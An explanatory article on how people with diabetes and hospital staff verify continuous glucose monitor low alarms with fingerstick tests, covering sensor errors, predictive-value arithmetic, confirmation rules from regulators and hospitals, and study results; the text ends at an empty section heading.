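# Checking glucose alarms by fingerstick, and what it shows about verifying AI warnings

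## Glucose sensors, low-glucose alarms and the fingerstick check

People with diabetes who take insulin can wear a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes and can sound an alarm when the estimate is low. Some of these alarms are false. The wearer can usually check an alarm within a minute or two by doing a fingerstick, which means pricking a finger and testing a drop of blood in a meter. Hospitals call this a point-of-care test. A confirmation rule is an instruction to check an automated warning against a second source before acting on it. Hospitals and police forces also have to decide whether such rules work for AI output, where the second source may be slower or harder to find.

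### Why insulin can cause a low

Insulin moves glucose out of the blood. A healthy pancreas releases less insulin as glucose falls, but injected insulin keeps working whatever the glucose level is. A person who has taken too much for the meal, eaten late or exercised hard can therefore develop hypoglycaemia (a low), meaning glucose below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL).

The body has other defences, but diabetes weakens them. Berry, Goodman and Heller (2025), in *The impact of technology on impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia*, describe how this happens in type 1 diabetes, the form in which the immune system damages the insulin-producing cells. During a low, the pancreas should release glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose, but people with type 1 diabetes lose this response early on. They still have adrenaline, which raises glucose and causes the sweating, tingling and shakiness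 that help people notice a low. Repeated lows weaken the adrenaline response too.

*The challenge of assessing impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia in diabetes* (Berry, Liarakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the glucose levels at which the body normally reacts to a low. Hormones respond at about 3.9 mmol/L, warning symptoms start at about 3.3, and confusion and other signs that the brain is short of glucose start at about 2.8. Between 3.3 and 2.8, a person feels unwell and can still do something about it. After many lows, the warning symptoms start at lower glucose levels, until confusion comes first, which is called impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. Most studies since 2020 have found it in 15% to 18% of people with type 1 diabetes, against about 25% in older work, although two recent studies found it in more than 30%. It raises the rate of severe hypoglycaemia, a low in which the person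 needs someone else's help, about sixfold. A severe low can cause unconsciousness and occasionally death. By one estimate, severe lows account for 8% of deaths among people with type 1 diabetes under 55.

For people with impaired awareness of low glucose, the alarm replaces the missing symptoms. In HypoDE, a six-month German trial covered in Berry and colleagues' review of the technology, people with impaired awareness or a recent severe low had about a third as many severe lows with a CGM as with fingersticks alone. That reduction can't all be credited to the alarm, since a CGM also shows its wearer the glucose level and its direction all day. In another study, the share of people with impaired awareness who had a severe low fell from 36.4% to 16% in the six months after they started using a CGM that had no alarm. Some CGM users still have severe lows. In a US registry, 10.8% of them reported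 more than one in the past year.

### What the sensor measures

The tip of a CGM sits in the interstitial fluid, the fluid between the cells under the skin, and measures glucose there rather than in the blood. In most models, an enzyme on the tip reacts with glucose and produces a small electric current, which software converts into a glucose reading. Glucose takes time to seep from the blood into this fluid, and the sensor takes more time to react and process the signal. Marks and Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, cite an experiment with labelled glucose in which the seepage alone took 6 minutes on average and 10 at most. In everyday use, researchers have found total lags of 5 to 40 minutes. Newer sensors have shorter lags, down to about 2 minutes, according to *Myths and methodologies* (2024), a paper on measuring glucose in research.

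The lag makes little difference while glucose is steady, but when glucose falls fast, the sensor reads too high. Choudhary and Amiel (2018), in *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, put the gap at 1 to 1.5 mmol/L, so the display can show a normal 4.5 when blood glucose is already 3.0. After the person eats, blood glucose recovers first and the sensor reads too low. The alarm keeps sounding although the person has already treated the low, and they may eat a second time.

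Sleeping on the sensor causes a different error. Pressure squeezes blood out of the tissue, glucose around the tip drops, and the sensor reports a low that exists only in that patch of skin. Marks and Wolfsdorf call this compression hypoglycaemia. It is more common at night and goes away soon after the sleeper rolls over.

The usual measure of sensor accuracy is the mean absolute relative difference, the average gap between the sensor and a reference measurement as a percentage of the reference. It was 26% for the first commercial CGM in 1999 and 9% to 10% for the main models in 2020. Krakauer, Travassos and colleagues (2025), in *Glucose alarms approach with flash glucose monitoring system*, report 8.2% in adults for a sensor released in 2024. This is an average over all glucose levels, so it is a limited guide to whether a particular alarm is true. *Myths and methodologies* cites a meta-analysis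 that found sensors poor at detecting lows in particular.

### Three kinds of low alarm

A threshold alarm sounds when the sensor reading crosses a level the user has chosen. Krakauer and colleagues relay Brazilian advice to set this level between 70 and 90 mg/dL (3.9 to 5.0 mmol/L) for children under six and frail older people, and between 70 and 80 for most others. Many alarms therefore go off, by design, before the wearer is low in the strict sense. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* that a higher setting catches more lows but also produces more unnecessary alarms.

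An urgent alarm works the same way at a fixed, more dangerous glucose level. On the Dexcom and Medtronic systems that Marks and Wolfsdorf reviewed, it sounded at 55 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L) and the user could not turn it off.

Dexcom, an American manufacturer, includes a predictive alarm in its G7 sensor. It sounds when its software predicts that glucose will reach 55 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L) within 20 minutes, whatever the current level. This makes the alarm hard to check. A fingerstick of 99 mg/dL (5.5 mmol/L) taken straight away does not show that the prediction was wrong, because glucose could still fall to 55 mg/dL in that time. A second fingerstick ten minutes later would be better evidence, but waiting for it uses up half the warning time.

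### Why a fingerstick can serve as a check

To do a fingerstick, the user pricks a fingertip with a lancet and touches the drop of blood, a microlitre or less, to a test strip in a meter. The test uses one strip and hurts a little. It is largely independent of the sensor because it uses a different device to test a different fluid from a different part of the body. Neither the lag nor pressure on the sensor can affect it.

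Sensors and fingerstick meters share some weaknesses. Some CGMs need a fingerstick every 12 hours for calibration, and an error in the meter reading then carries over into the sensor's readings. Many sensors and meters also use the same enzyme. Marks and Wolfsdorf list paracetamol (acetaminophen) as a cause of falsely high readings in meters and in several older sensors, so a person who has taken it could get a falsely high reading from both devices.

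Meters make errors too. The international standard for meters requires 95% of readings to fall within 15 mg/dL (0.8 mmol/L) of the reference when glucose is under 100 mg/dL. For sensors certified to work with insulin pumps, the US Food and Drug Administration requires more than 85% of readings to fall within the same margin when glucose is under 70 mg/dL. By these standards, meters should be modestly more accurate, but not every meter is. When researchers tested 18 best-selling models three times each against a similar standard, only 6 passed every time. Cold hands and expired strips can also distort the result. For someone checking a low alarm, sugar on the fingertip is probably the worst source of error, because it raises the reading. A person who drinks fruit juice and then tests with sticky fingers may wrongly conclude that the alarm was false.

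Doctors and regulators call it adjunctive use when someone uses a sensor's readings only together with a fingerstick, and non-adjunctive use when they act on the readings alone.

### Four outcomes and three responses

At any moment the alarm is either sounding or silent, and the wearer is either low or not.

| | Glucose is low | Glucose is not low |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | True alarm | False alarm |
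| **No alarm** | Missed low | Correct silence |

The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value (PPV). The share of silent periods in which nothing is wrong is the negative predictive value (NPV). Both depend on how often the wearer goes low as well as on the sensor. Suppose a sensor sounds in 90% of the periods when its wearer is low and in 5% of the periods when the wearer is not. If the wearer is low in one period out of 20, then

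PPV = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 49%,

and the NPV is about 99%. Give the same sensor to someone who is low in one period out of five and the PPV rises to 82%. The device is no better than before, but its alarms now deserve a good deal more belief.

Suppose an alarm wakes someone at 3 a.m. with a reading of 3.4 mmol/L (61 mg/dL). The reading may be low because they took too much insulin with dinner or because they are lying on the sensor. They can act on the alarm, ignore it, or cross-check it by looking at independent data to decide whether it is true.

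Acting on a low-glucose alarm means eating or drinking something sugary. If the low is real, this is the right response, and the main danger is taking too much while the lagging sensor keeps the alarm sounding. If the alarm is false, the sugar raises a normal glucose level, and the wearer may wake up with high glucose. Giza and colleagues report that children and parents upset by alerts overtreat lows with carbohydrate, causing a peak afterwards. Choudhary and Amiel describe the same result when an insulin pump predicts a low and stops delivery, and the wearer also eats in response to the alarm. One needless snack does little harm, but a habit of them means high glucose, which over the years damages eyes, nerves and kidneys.

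Ignoring a false alarm does no harm, and the wearer gets back to sleep. If the alarm was true, glucose may keep falling, to below 2.8 mmol/L, while the only person who could treat it is asleep or confused. Some wearers fail to respond without having decided to. Choudhary and Amiel note that wearers often sleep through night alarms, which may disturb their partners more. Others have heard so many false alarms that they respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

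To check an alarm at night, a person has to turn on the light, find the meter and prick a finger. If the result is 3.1 mmol/L, they need to eat right away, and if it is 6.2, they can go back to sleep. The check keeps them awake a few more minutes, leaves a sore finger and slightly delays treatment if the low is real. For someone with normal awareness of lows, sweating and trembling are also evidence that the alarm is right. Someone with impaired awareness can feel well at 2.9, so they can't rely on feeling well to rule out a low.

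None of these responses helps with a missed low, because the alarm does not sound and nothing prompts a test. A rule for confirming alarms can catch only false alarms.

### When acting without a check is over-trust

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing while it is silent. A parent relies on a CGM when they stop testing a child's blood at 2 a.m. because they expect the alarm to sound if glucose is low. A sensible user would comply more with an alarm that has a high PPV and rely more on one that has a high NPV.

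Two further terms describe excessive trust. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it arises when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is following an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. An example may be a wearer who eats because the display shows a low, without considering that they have been lying on the sensor for an hour.

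Both terms imply a mistake, and it is easy to apply them too quickly. Let *p* be the PPV. Say that treating a false alarm costs *T*, that leaving a true low untreated costs *L*, and that a fingerstick costs *C* in sleep, pain and delay. If the fingerstick is always right, the average cost of each response to an alarm is:

- eat at once: (1 − *p*) × *T*
- ignore it: *p* × *L*
- check first: *C*

Checking is better than eating at once only if *C* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *T*. With invented figures of 10 for *T*, 500 for *L* and 2 for *C*, checking is better whenever fewer than 80% of alarms are true. At a PPV of 50%, the average loss is 5 from eating at once and 2 from checking. At 90%, the average loss from eating at once falls to 1, so the person who eats without testing and goes back to sleep has made the better choice. Ignoring the alarm is better than checking only if fewer than one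 alarm in 250 is true.

Acting without a check is therefore over-trust only if the check would have been worth doing. We cannot judge that from a count of unchecked alarms without some idea of the PPV and of how serious each mistake would be. Checking should also become less worthwhile as sensors improve. This fits a computer simulation cited by Choudhary and Amiel, in which acting on the sensor alone led to more lows as sensor error grew, with a sharp change at an average error of about 10%.

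Meter errors weaken the case for checking first. If the meter wrongly clears one in 50 true alarms, then at a PPV of 50% the average harm from checking rises from 2 to 7, which is more than the 5 from eating at once. This probably overstates the harm, since the alarm will keep sounding and the wearer can test again. Still, the added harm grows with *L*, so there is a reasonable argument for a person with impaired awareness who lives alone to eat first and test afterwards. A needless snack does more harm when the wearer's pump has already cut off the insulin, which strengthens the case for doing the fingerstick first.

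## What the confirmation rules ask for

Regulators, licensing agencies and hospitals set different rules for when to check a sensor. Some require a fingerstick every time the sensor reads low, or before every insulin dose. Others require one only when something seems wrong, such as when a reading doesn't match how the person feels. Since 2016, rules for everyday life have moved from checking every time to checking only when something seems wrong, but most hospital guidance still calls for a check every time.

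### The US label change of 2016

Until December 2016, US labels limited CGMs to adjunctive use, which meant a wearer had to do a fingerstick before taking insulin, whatever the sensor showed. On 20 December 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the Dexcom G5 to replace fingersticks for treatment decisions in people aged two and over. It was the first CGM with that approval, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Expands Indication for Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*.

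A fingerstick before insulin protects mainly against a sensor that reads too high. Someone whose sensor shows 14 mmol/L when their blood glucose is 8 may inject insulin they don't need, which can cause a real low. If they believe a false low alarm, they eat sugar they didn't need. The old labels therefore put the check before insulin, where a mistake would do the most harm, rather than at the low alarm.

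Dexcom (2016) advertised the new approval as letting people make daily decisions "without painful finger pricks". But wearers still needed at least two fingersticks a day to calibrate the G5, as the American College of Physicians noted in *Continuous glucose monitoring system approved to direct therapy* (2017). Calibration differs from confirming an alarm because it happens on a schedule. A wearer who finds at breakfast that the sensor is reading 2 mmol/L too low has learned something useful about the sensor, but too late to help them decide how to respond to the alarm that woke them at 3 a.m.

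### UK drivers

The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) used to require drivers on insulin to do a fingerstick no more than two hours before driving and again after every two hours of driving. It later let car drivers and motorcyclists use a sensor for these tests. The rules in DVLA's *New guidelines will make testing requirements simpler for drivers* still required them to do a fingerstick if the sensor showed 4.0 mmol/L or below, if they had symptoms of low glucose, or if the reading did not fit their symptoms. Every low reading therefore needed a check, even if the driver had good reason to believe it.

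DVLA dropped the 4.0 threshold on 7 November 2025, according to govdiff's *Diabetes mellitus* (2025), a record of edits to the agency's guidance for doctors. The current version, DVLA's *Diabetes mellitus*, advises drivers to use a sensor approved for non-adjunctive use. They must also carry a fingerstick meter in case the sensor stops working or gives readings that do not match how they feel.

On the same day, bus and lorry drivers gained the right to use sensors at work. DVLA's *A guide for drivers with insulin treated diabetes* tells them to pull over safely before testing their glucose or even looking at the device. On a motorway, finding somewhere to stop may take far longer than the fingerstick.

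Before the change, a guest speaker told DVLA's medical advisers that the Dexcom G6 was reliable enough to replace fingersticks for airline pilots on insulin. The minutes (DVLA, 2025) also record that 89% of respondents to a consultation supported sensors for bus and lorry drivers, which shows that the change was popular but is not evidence about the sensors' accuracy.

Some official sources give drivers conflicting rules for the same reading. My Diabetes My Way, an NHS Scotland website, says that bus and lorry drivers may use sensors, but still tells drivers to confirm any reading of 4.0 or below.

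Unlike checking alarms, checking by exception can catch a low that set off no alarm. A driver who is sweating and shaking while the sensor shows 6.0 would do a fingerstick because the symptoms don't match the reading. But this depends on the driver having symptoms, so it does not help someone with impaired awareness.

DVLA deals with this by restricting who may drive. Drivers on insulin must be able to recognise symptoms in time to stop safely, and they should set their alarms above 4.0 while driving. Anyone who comes to depend on alarms to recognise a low must stop driving and tell the agency. The rule is a poor model for people who have lost their warning symptoms, because DVLA does not let them drive.

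The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, may also require a fingerstick to confirm low sensor readings, but the wording of any such rule is unverified. Stamford's *CGM for children and young people with type 1 diabetes* quotes NICE's March 2022 advice to offer real-time CGM to all children and young people with type 1 diabetes, along with education for them and their families, but does not mention a confirmation rule.

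### Why hospitals still check

*Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* (Thabit and Schofield, 2024) reports that most professional guidance for hospitals still recommends confirming sensor readings with a point-of-care test, because sensors' accuracy in inpatients is uncertain. Illness is one reason for the uncertainty. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) lists poor circulation, severe anaemia and acidosis (too much acid in the blood) among the causes of wrong readings. It adds that the FDA said in 2020 that it did not object to hospitals using continuous glucose monitors, but has still not formally approved that use.

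*Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2024), part of the American Diabetes Association's standards for 2025, recommends that patients keep wearing their own CGM in hospital if staff have the training and resources to support it. Staff should do a point-of-care test whenever they decide on an insulin dose or assess a possible low. Patients should tell a nurse when an alarm sounds so that the nurse can confirm it. The 2026 edition expands the discussion of hospital technology.

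DIATEC, a trial at two Danish hospitals, had a similar rule for low readings. It compared insulin dosing guided by sensors with dosing guided by fingersticks in patients with type 2 diabetes. In the sensor group, an alarm sounded on the diabetes team's tablets and phones when the reading fell below 3.9 mmol/L. *Summary of clinical investigation plan for The DIATEC trial* (Olsen, Klarskov and colleagues, 2024) states that a fingerstick must confirm any such reading, because sensors are less accurate when glucose is low. It does not require this for high alarms, which sounded only after two hours above 13.9 mmol/L.

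The DIATEC rule had two large gaps. The diabetes team worked from about 08:00 to 15:00 on weekdays, roughly 35 of the 168 hours in a week. At other times, ward nurses managed glucose with fingersticks alone and could not see the sensor data, so nobody could confirm a sensor low at 3 a.m.

The other gap was that the team adjusted insulin each day using sensor data alone. After three consecutive overnight readings between 3.0 and 3.8, the team would cut the patient's long-acting insulin by 20%. A patient who had lain on the sensor for a while could therefore get less insulin the next day, even though no fingerstick had shown a low. The protocol did require the team to switch to fingerstick results if repeated pressure errors made the sensor data unusable.

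Patients in the sensor group spent about 15 percentage points more of their time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L and had fewer lows. Because the sensors came with a dosing protocol and a specialist team, we can't tell from this result how much the confirmation rule contributed.

A few hospitals confirm sensor readings only in certain cases. In *Association of continuous glucose monitoring with in-hospital adverse outcomes*, a study in intensive care, staff reviewed sensor readings alongside point-of-care results. They did a confirmatory test before changing treatment if the patient had shock or marked swelling, if glucose was changing fast, or if they suspected a sensor fault. *Empowering Hospitalized Patients With Diabetes* (2024) describes a policy at Stanford Health Care in California that lets staff use patients' own sensors in place of fingersticks. Stanford monitors the sensors' accuracy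 and has built this validation into its electronic health record. Such monitoring can show that a sensor is generally reliable, but a reliable sensor can still give a false low reading if the patient lies on it at night.

### The international statement of September 2026

The position statement by Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues is the most detailed set of hospital rules so far. A panel of 26 specialists wrote it for adults who are not critically ill. The American, European and Australian diabetes associations and the UK's hospital diabetes group endorsed it.

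For the first 24 hours after a sensor is inserted, the panel wants staff to do extra point-of-care tests before meals, at bedtime and during the night. If the patient is not eating, staff should test every four to six hours instead of before meals.

They should also test whenever there is reason to doubt the sensor's accuracy. The panel's examples are a reading below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) or above 15.0 mmol/L (270 mg/dL), a reading that does not fit the patient's symptoms or condition, and a substance that interferes with the sensor. Paracetamol above the recommended dose, vitamin C and the drug hydroxyurea can interfere with some sensors. Nobody has tested the effect of many other hospital drugs.

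The statement therefore combines both approaches. Very low and very high readings need a check every time, and those in between need one only if something seems wrong.

For most patients, the panel recommends setting the low alarm at 4.4 mmol/L (80 mg/dL), above the level that calls for a fingerstick. An alarm at 4.2 warns the nurse that glucose is getting low but does not require a test. If the reading then falls to 3.8, the nurse should do a fingerstick. Someone has to keep watching the reading after the first alarm, or the check may never happen.

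### When the sensor and the meter disagree

The rules differ most in what they tell people to do with the result of the check.

| Rule | When to do a fingerstick | If the results conflict |
|---|---|---|
| US labels before December 2016 | Before an insulin dose | Use the meter reading for the dose |
| UK car drivers until November 2025 | Sensor at 4.0 mmol/L or below, symptoms of a low, or a mismatch with symptoms | Not stated in the guidance for doctors |
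| UK drivers since November 2025 | Sensor not working, or a mismatch with how the driver feels | Not stated in the guidance for doctors |
| American Diabetes Association, 2025 standards | Insulin dosing decisions and possible lows | Repeat a test that does not fit the patient's condition, then use the laboratory |
| DIATEC trial | Sensor low, below 3.9 mmol/L | The low is unconfirmed |
| International statement, 2026 | First 24 hours, below 3.9 or above 15.0 mmol/L, mismatch with symptoms, or interfering substances | Act on the lower reading |

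The American Diabetes Association's advice covers errors in fingerstick readings. Poor circulation, swelling, anaemia and some drugs can distort readings in hospital patients. If a reading does not fit the patient's condition, staff should repeat the test and, if the second result is similar, send a sample to the laboratory. The association particularly recommends this when a patient has a low reading but no symptoms. Laboratory tests are more accurate than bedside meters, but a patient whose glucose may be low should get sugar without waiting for the laboratory result.

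The international panel allows the sensor and meter to differ by up to 20% when the sensor reads above 5.6 mmol/L (100 mg/dL), and by up to 1.1 mmol/L (20 mg/dL) below that level. If the gap is larger, staff should calibrate the sensor against the meter, provided the model allows it and glucose is stable. If the gap persists, they should replace the sensor or stop using it.

These limits test the sensor's accuracy, and a sensor can pass even when its alarm is false. If the sensor reads 3.5 mmol/L and the meter reads 4.5, the gap of 1.0 is acceptable, although only the sensor shows a low. If the sensor reads 3.2 and the meter reads 1.9, the gap is too large, but the alarm was right and the patient needs sugar immediately.

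When the readings disagree, the panel advises staff to act on the lower one. Suppose a patient is lying on the sensor, which reads 3.4, and a fingerstick gives 6.2. The nurse acts on the 3.4 and treats a low that the patient does not have. Under this rule, any sensor reading below 3.9 leads to treatment, so a fingerstick cannot cancel a false low alarm.

The fingerstick may still show that glucose is even lower than the sensor indicated, or that the sensor needs replacing, which could prevent the next false alarm. The rule works well for other errors. If the sensor reads 16.5 and the meter 9.0, acting on the lower reading avoids a dangerous dose of insulin. If the sensor reads 5.2 and the meter 3.1, the patient gets treatment for a low that the sensor missed.

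The invented costs from the previous section roughly illustrate the trade-off for low alarms. If half the alarms are true, testing first and then following the lower reading costs 7 on average, 2 more than treating every alarm at once, because the nurse does the fingerstick and still treats every patient. Following the meter also costs 7 if it wrongly clears one true alarm in 50, and less if it makes fewer such errors.

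The panel's rule is better than following the meter only if the meter makes more errors, or an untreated low is more harmful, than in these figures. Both could well be true for a frail patient with poor circulation. The panel gives the advice its lowest evidence grade, expert opinion, and says the advice is meant to reduce the risk of lows.

It would be safer to move the patient off the sensor and test again a few minutes later than to recalibrate at once. Recalibrating at once might spare the patient the needless sugar, because the sensor would then read about 6.2 as well. But if pressure caused the error, the sensor could read too high once the patient rolled over, and might miss a real low.

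Under the DIATEC rule, a nurse would probably not have treated a patient with a sensor reading of 3.4 and a fingerstick reading of 6.2, because the fingerstick had not confirmed the low. The DIATEC protocol and the international statement share a first author, Mikkel Olsen, so even closely related hospital rules can give a nurse opposite instructions about the same false alarm.

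## How often a low alarm is false, and how often hospital staff check it

A rule for handling false alarms matters more when false alarms are common. In the trial Dexcom reports for its G7 sensor, about one low alarm in eight was false. In the few hospital studies that counted false lows, most low sensor readings were false, and in one study all were. Sensors make larger errors in hospitals, but much of the difference arises because some patients there rarely have low glucose.

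### How the PPV depends on how common lows are

The PPV example in the first section combined three quantities that have standard names. Sensitivity is the share of true lows that the sensor shows as low, specificity is the share of normal glucose levels that it shows as normal, and prevalence is how often the wearer is truly low. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

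The numerator is the number of true alarms, and the denominator is the number of all alarms, true and false. As an example, we can follow a hypothetical sensor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 through 10,000 readings.

| Readings that are truly low | True lows shown | False lows shown | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 0.29 |
| 3% | 240 | 194 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 0.82 |

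The number of false lows hardly changes across the rows, while the number of true lows rises tenfold. When lows are rare, making the sensor more sensitive raises the PPV only slightly. Even if the sensor caught every low, the PPV at 1% would rise only from 0.29 to 0.34. Cutting the rate of false lows at normal glucose from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise it to 0.80.

The table counts readings, not alarms. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes needs about 35 days to take 10,000, so 198 false lows come to nearly six a day. They tend to occur in runs, because someone who lies on a sensor usually stays there for a while. If each run lasts half an hour and sets off one alarm, the wearer gets about one false alarm a day.

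### From sensor trials to hospital wards

Dexcom's user guide for the G7 reports the PPV as the "true alert rate". With the alarm set at 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), 86.9% of low alarms in adults were true. Dexcom counted an alarm as true if blood glucose was at or below the setting within 15 minutes before or after it sounded. This window favors the sensor, but some allowance is fair because the lag alone can put sensor readings several minutes behind blood glucose.

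The figure may be different on a hospital ward, because accuracy trials can contain far more lows than a ward does. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Medtronic's Simplera sensor describes a trial in which staff deliberately lowered participants' glucose. Laboratory glucose was under 70 mg/dL in 2,265 of the 15,405 comparisons, or 15%. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring–Guided Insulin Infusion in Critically Ill Patients Promotes Safety* (Giovannetti, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on intensive care patients in San Diego, whose sensors showed glucose below 70 for only 0.5% of the time. The invented sensor above would have a PPV of about 0.87 in the Medtronic trial and about 0.17 in San Diego.

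Results from another group of intensive care patients, 19 people with COVID-19, fit this pattern. In that study by Faulds and colleagues, reviewed in *The Role of Remote Glucose Management Using Real-time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* (Logothetis, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), none of the sensor readings below 70 mg/dL had a matching fingerstick below 70. After the first day, the sensors showed glucose that low only 0.16% of the time, so there were few true lows to detect.

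Some false lows occur when glucose is just above the low threshold of 70 mg/dL. In the Simplera trial, the sensor read "below 50 mg/dL" in 207 comparisons. The laboratory value was under 70 in 169 of them, between 70 and 80 mg/dL (3.9 to 4.4 mmol/L) in 28, and 80 or more in ten. The 28 were false by the definition of a low, but a person at 72 loses very little by drinking some juice.

### What makes a sensor read falsely low

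Pressure on the sensor is the best-documented cause of false low alarms. *Susceptibility of interstitial continuous glucose monitor performance to sleeping position* (2013) describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers wore four sensors, two on each side of the abdomen, while a camera recorded how they slept. The median of the four readings usually stayed between 70 and 110 mg/dL. Occasionally one sensor differed from the median by more than 25 mg/dL (1.4 mmol/L), and this was strongly associated with the volunteer lying on that sensor. Most of these deviations were sudden drops, although a few were rises. The other sensors did not drop at the same time, so the fall was local to the squeezed tissue.

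Logothetis and colleagues report that hospital patients' sensors also read falsely low when staff turned the patients face down or bathed them, and when a blood pressure cuff squeezed the sensor. Shock, cardiac arrest and deliberate cooling had a similar effect without pressure on the sensor, because less blood reached the skin. A sensor can therefore be least accurate in the sickest patients, who may be unable to describe symptoms.

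The lag causes false lows during recovery, and it also hides real lows while glucose is falling. *Accuracy and reliability of a continuous glucose monitoring system* (van Baal, Raess and colleagues, 2025) reports this in 63 people at a hospital in Essen. Doctors gave them intravenous insulin as part of a hormone test, aiming for a glucose below 40 mg/dL (2.2 mmol/L). The sensors read higher than blood glucose at 15, 45 and 60 minutes, and the difference had gone by 90 minutes. Across all 92 people in the study, including some with diabetes, 41.7% of sensor readings were more than 20 mg/dL off when glucose was falling by more than 1 mg/dL a minute, compared with 16.2% when it was steady or rising slowly.

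The timing of the fingerstick matters. If a nurse gives juice when the alarm sounds and does the test 15 minutes later, the meter may show 4.8 mmol/L while the sensor still shows 3.4, and the nurse could wrongly conclude that the alarm was false.

Sensors are also less accurate on their first day. The Simplera's average error was 13.7% on day 1 and between 9.0% and 10.2% on each later day. For the G7 in adults, Dexcom reports an average error of 10.1% at the beginning of wear and 7.6% in the middle. These averages include readings that are too high, so they don't show how many extra low alarms occur on the first day. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in the Management of Neonates With Persistent Hypoglycemia*, a small study of newborns, describes 13 episodes in which a baby's sensor read below 2.6 mmol/L (47 mg/dL) for more than an hour. Only two were real, and seven of the 11 false ones came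 within 24 hours of inserting the sensor. In the study by Faulds and colleagues, one new sensor showed 40 to 55 mg/dL for three and a half hours, and repeated calibration did not fix it. Early errors like these support the extra tests that Olsen and colleagues recommend in the first 24 hours.

Drugs cause fewer false lows than safety warnings might suggest. Marks and Wolfsdorf list aspirin as a cause of falsely low readings on Abbott's widely used FreeStyle Libre sensor. But vitamin C and paracetamol raise readings where they interfere, so they are more likely to hide a real low than to set off a false alarm. In Essen, where patients wore a later Libre model, 13% were taking aspirin, none more than 100 mg a day. Van Baal and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they excluded everyone on a drug that might interfere.

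### The Manchester study

The fullest count of checked sensor lows comes from *Inpatient continuous glucose monitoring halves the risk of hypoglycemia* (Chandra, De Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of 13 inpatients with congenital hyperinsulinism at Royal Manchester Children's Hospital. In this rare condition, the pancreas releases too much insulin even when glucose is low, and repeated lows can damage the brain. Twelve of the patients were babies aged seven months or younger, and the other was 14 years old. None was in hospital for diabetes, and most were on glucose drips and glucagon to keep their glucose up.

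All 13 wore a Dexcom G6 or G7 between September 2022 and November 2025, for 627 days in total. Staff did fingersticks to verify low alarms and when the specialist team judged them necessary. The researchers later looked through the stored sensor data for lows, defined as at least three readings in a row below 3.5 mmol/L (63 mg/dL), which means 15 minutes or more. They found 915 and searched the hospital laboratory's database for a fingerstick taken during each one.

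| Sensor lows | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 915 | 100% |
| With a fingerstick | 721 | 79% of all |
| Confirmed (fingerstick below 3.5 mmol/L) | 273 | 38% of those tested |
| Refuted (fingerstick 3.5 mmol/L or above) | 448 | 62% of those tested |
| Without a fingerstick | 194 | 21% of all |

The PPV among the tested lows was therefore 38%. For the whole set, it would be 51% if all 194 untested lows were real and 30% if none were.

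The PPV was this low because the sensors were inaccurate in these patients, not because lows were rare. Fingersticks found 416 lows among 3,504 paired readings, or 12%, although staff tested more when an alarm sounded, which inflates the share. The sensors' average error was 24.1%, more than twice what manufacturers report. They read 0.43 mmol/L too high on average but still produced 448 false lows, so the errors must have varied widely in both directions.

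In some of the 448 refuted lows, the sensor and fingerstick readings probably differed only slightly. A fingerstick of 3.6 was enough to refute a sensor reading of 3.4, and a meter can easily be wrong by more than that. A fingerstick done after staff had treated the child could also have refuted a real low. Chandra and colleagues do not break the refuted lows down by how far apart the two readings were.

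The study did not measure how many alarms staff checked, so the 79% should not be read as that share. The researchers worked from sensor traces and had no log of when alarms sounded or whether anyone heard them. An untested low does not prove that staff ignored an alarm, because the low might have ended before a nurse reached the bed, or a nurse might have treated it without testing. Some of the 721 tests may also have fallen within a low by chance rather than in response to an alarm, because these children had frequent scheduled fingersticks.

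The paper also gives two different counts of lows without a fingerstick, first 194 and later 146. Only 194 fits the other totals. If 146 were correct, staff would have tested during 84% of the lows. The paper reports that the 146 lows lasted 32 minutes on average, with no sensor reading under 2.7 mmol/L.

The other contradiction concerns sensitivity, which the abstract gives as 56.7%. The main text gives it as 38.8%, and uses 56.7% for the share of fingerstick lows for which the sensor also read low at some point within 15 minutes before or after. At 38.8% sensitivity, the sensor was showing a normal level about six in ten times when a fingerstick found a low.

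Chandra and colleagues estimate that the alarms cut the children's time in hypoglycaemia by about half, or 20.5 minutes a day. They had no comparison group, so they assumed that without the alarm each confirmed low would have lasted until the next scheduled fingerstick. They acknowledge that staff may have scheduled fewer fingersticks because the sensor reassured them, which would exaggerate the benefit. The size of the reduction is therefore doubtful, but the alarms very likely led to earlier treatment for at least some of the 273 confirmed lows.

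Staff in Manchester tested 2.6 sensor lows for every one they confirmed. Giovannetti and colleagues timed bedside tests in San Diego with a stopwatch and found that they took an average of 4 minutes 59 seconds, including fetching supplies and scanning the patient's identification. At that rate, the Manchester staff would have spent about 13 minutes testing for each low they confirmed. That time seems well spent for a child at risk of brain injury. Chandra and colleagues argue that false alarms are less of a burden in hospital than at home, because staff share the work with parents.

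With the invented costs from the first section and a PPV of 38%, testing is clearly better than treating every alarm immediately, with a cost of 2 compared with 6.2. But if the meter wrongly clears one true alarm in 50, the cost of testing rises to 5.8, which removes most of its advantage.

### Protocols that let staff act on the sensor

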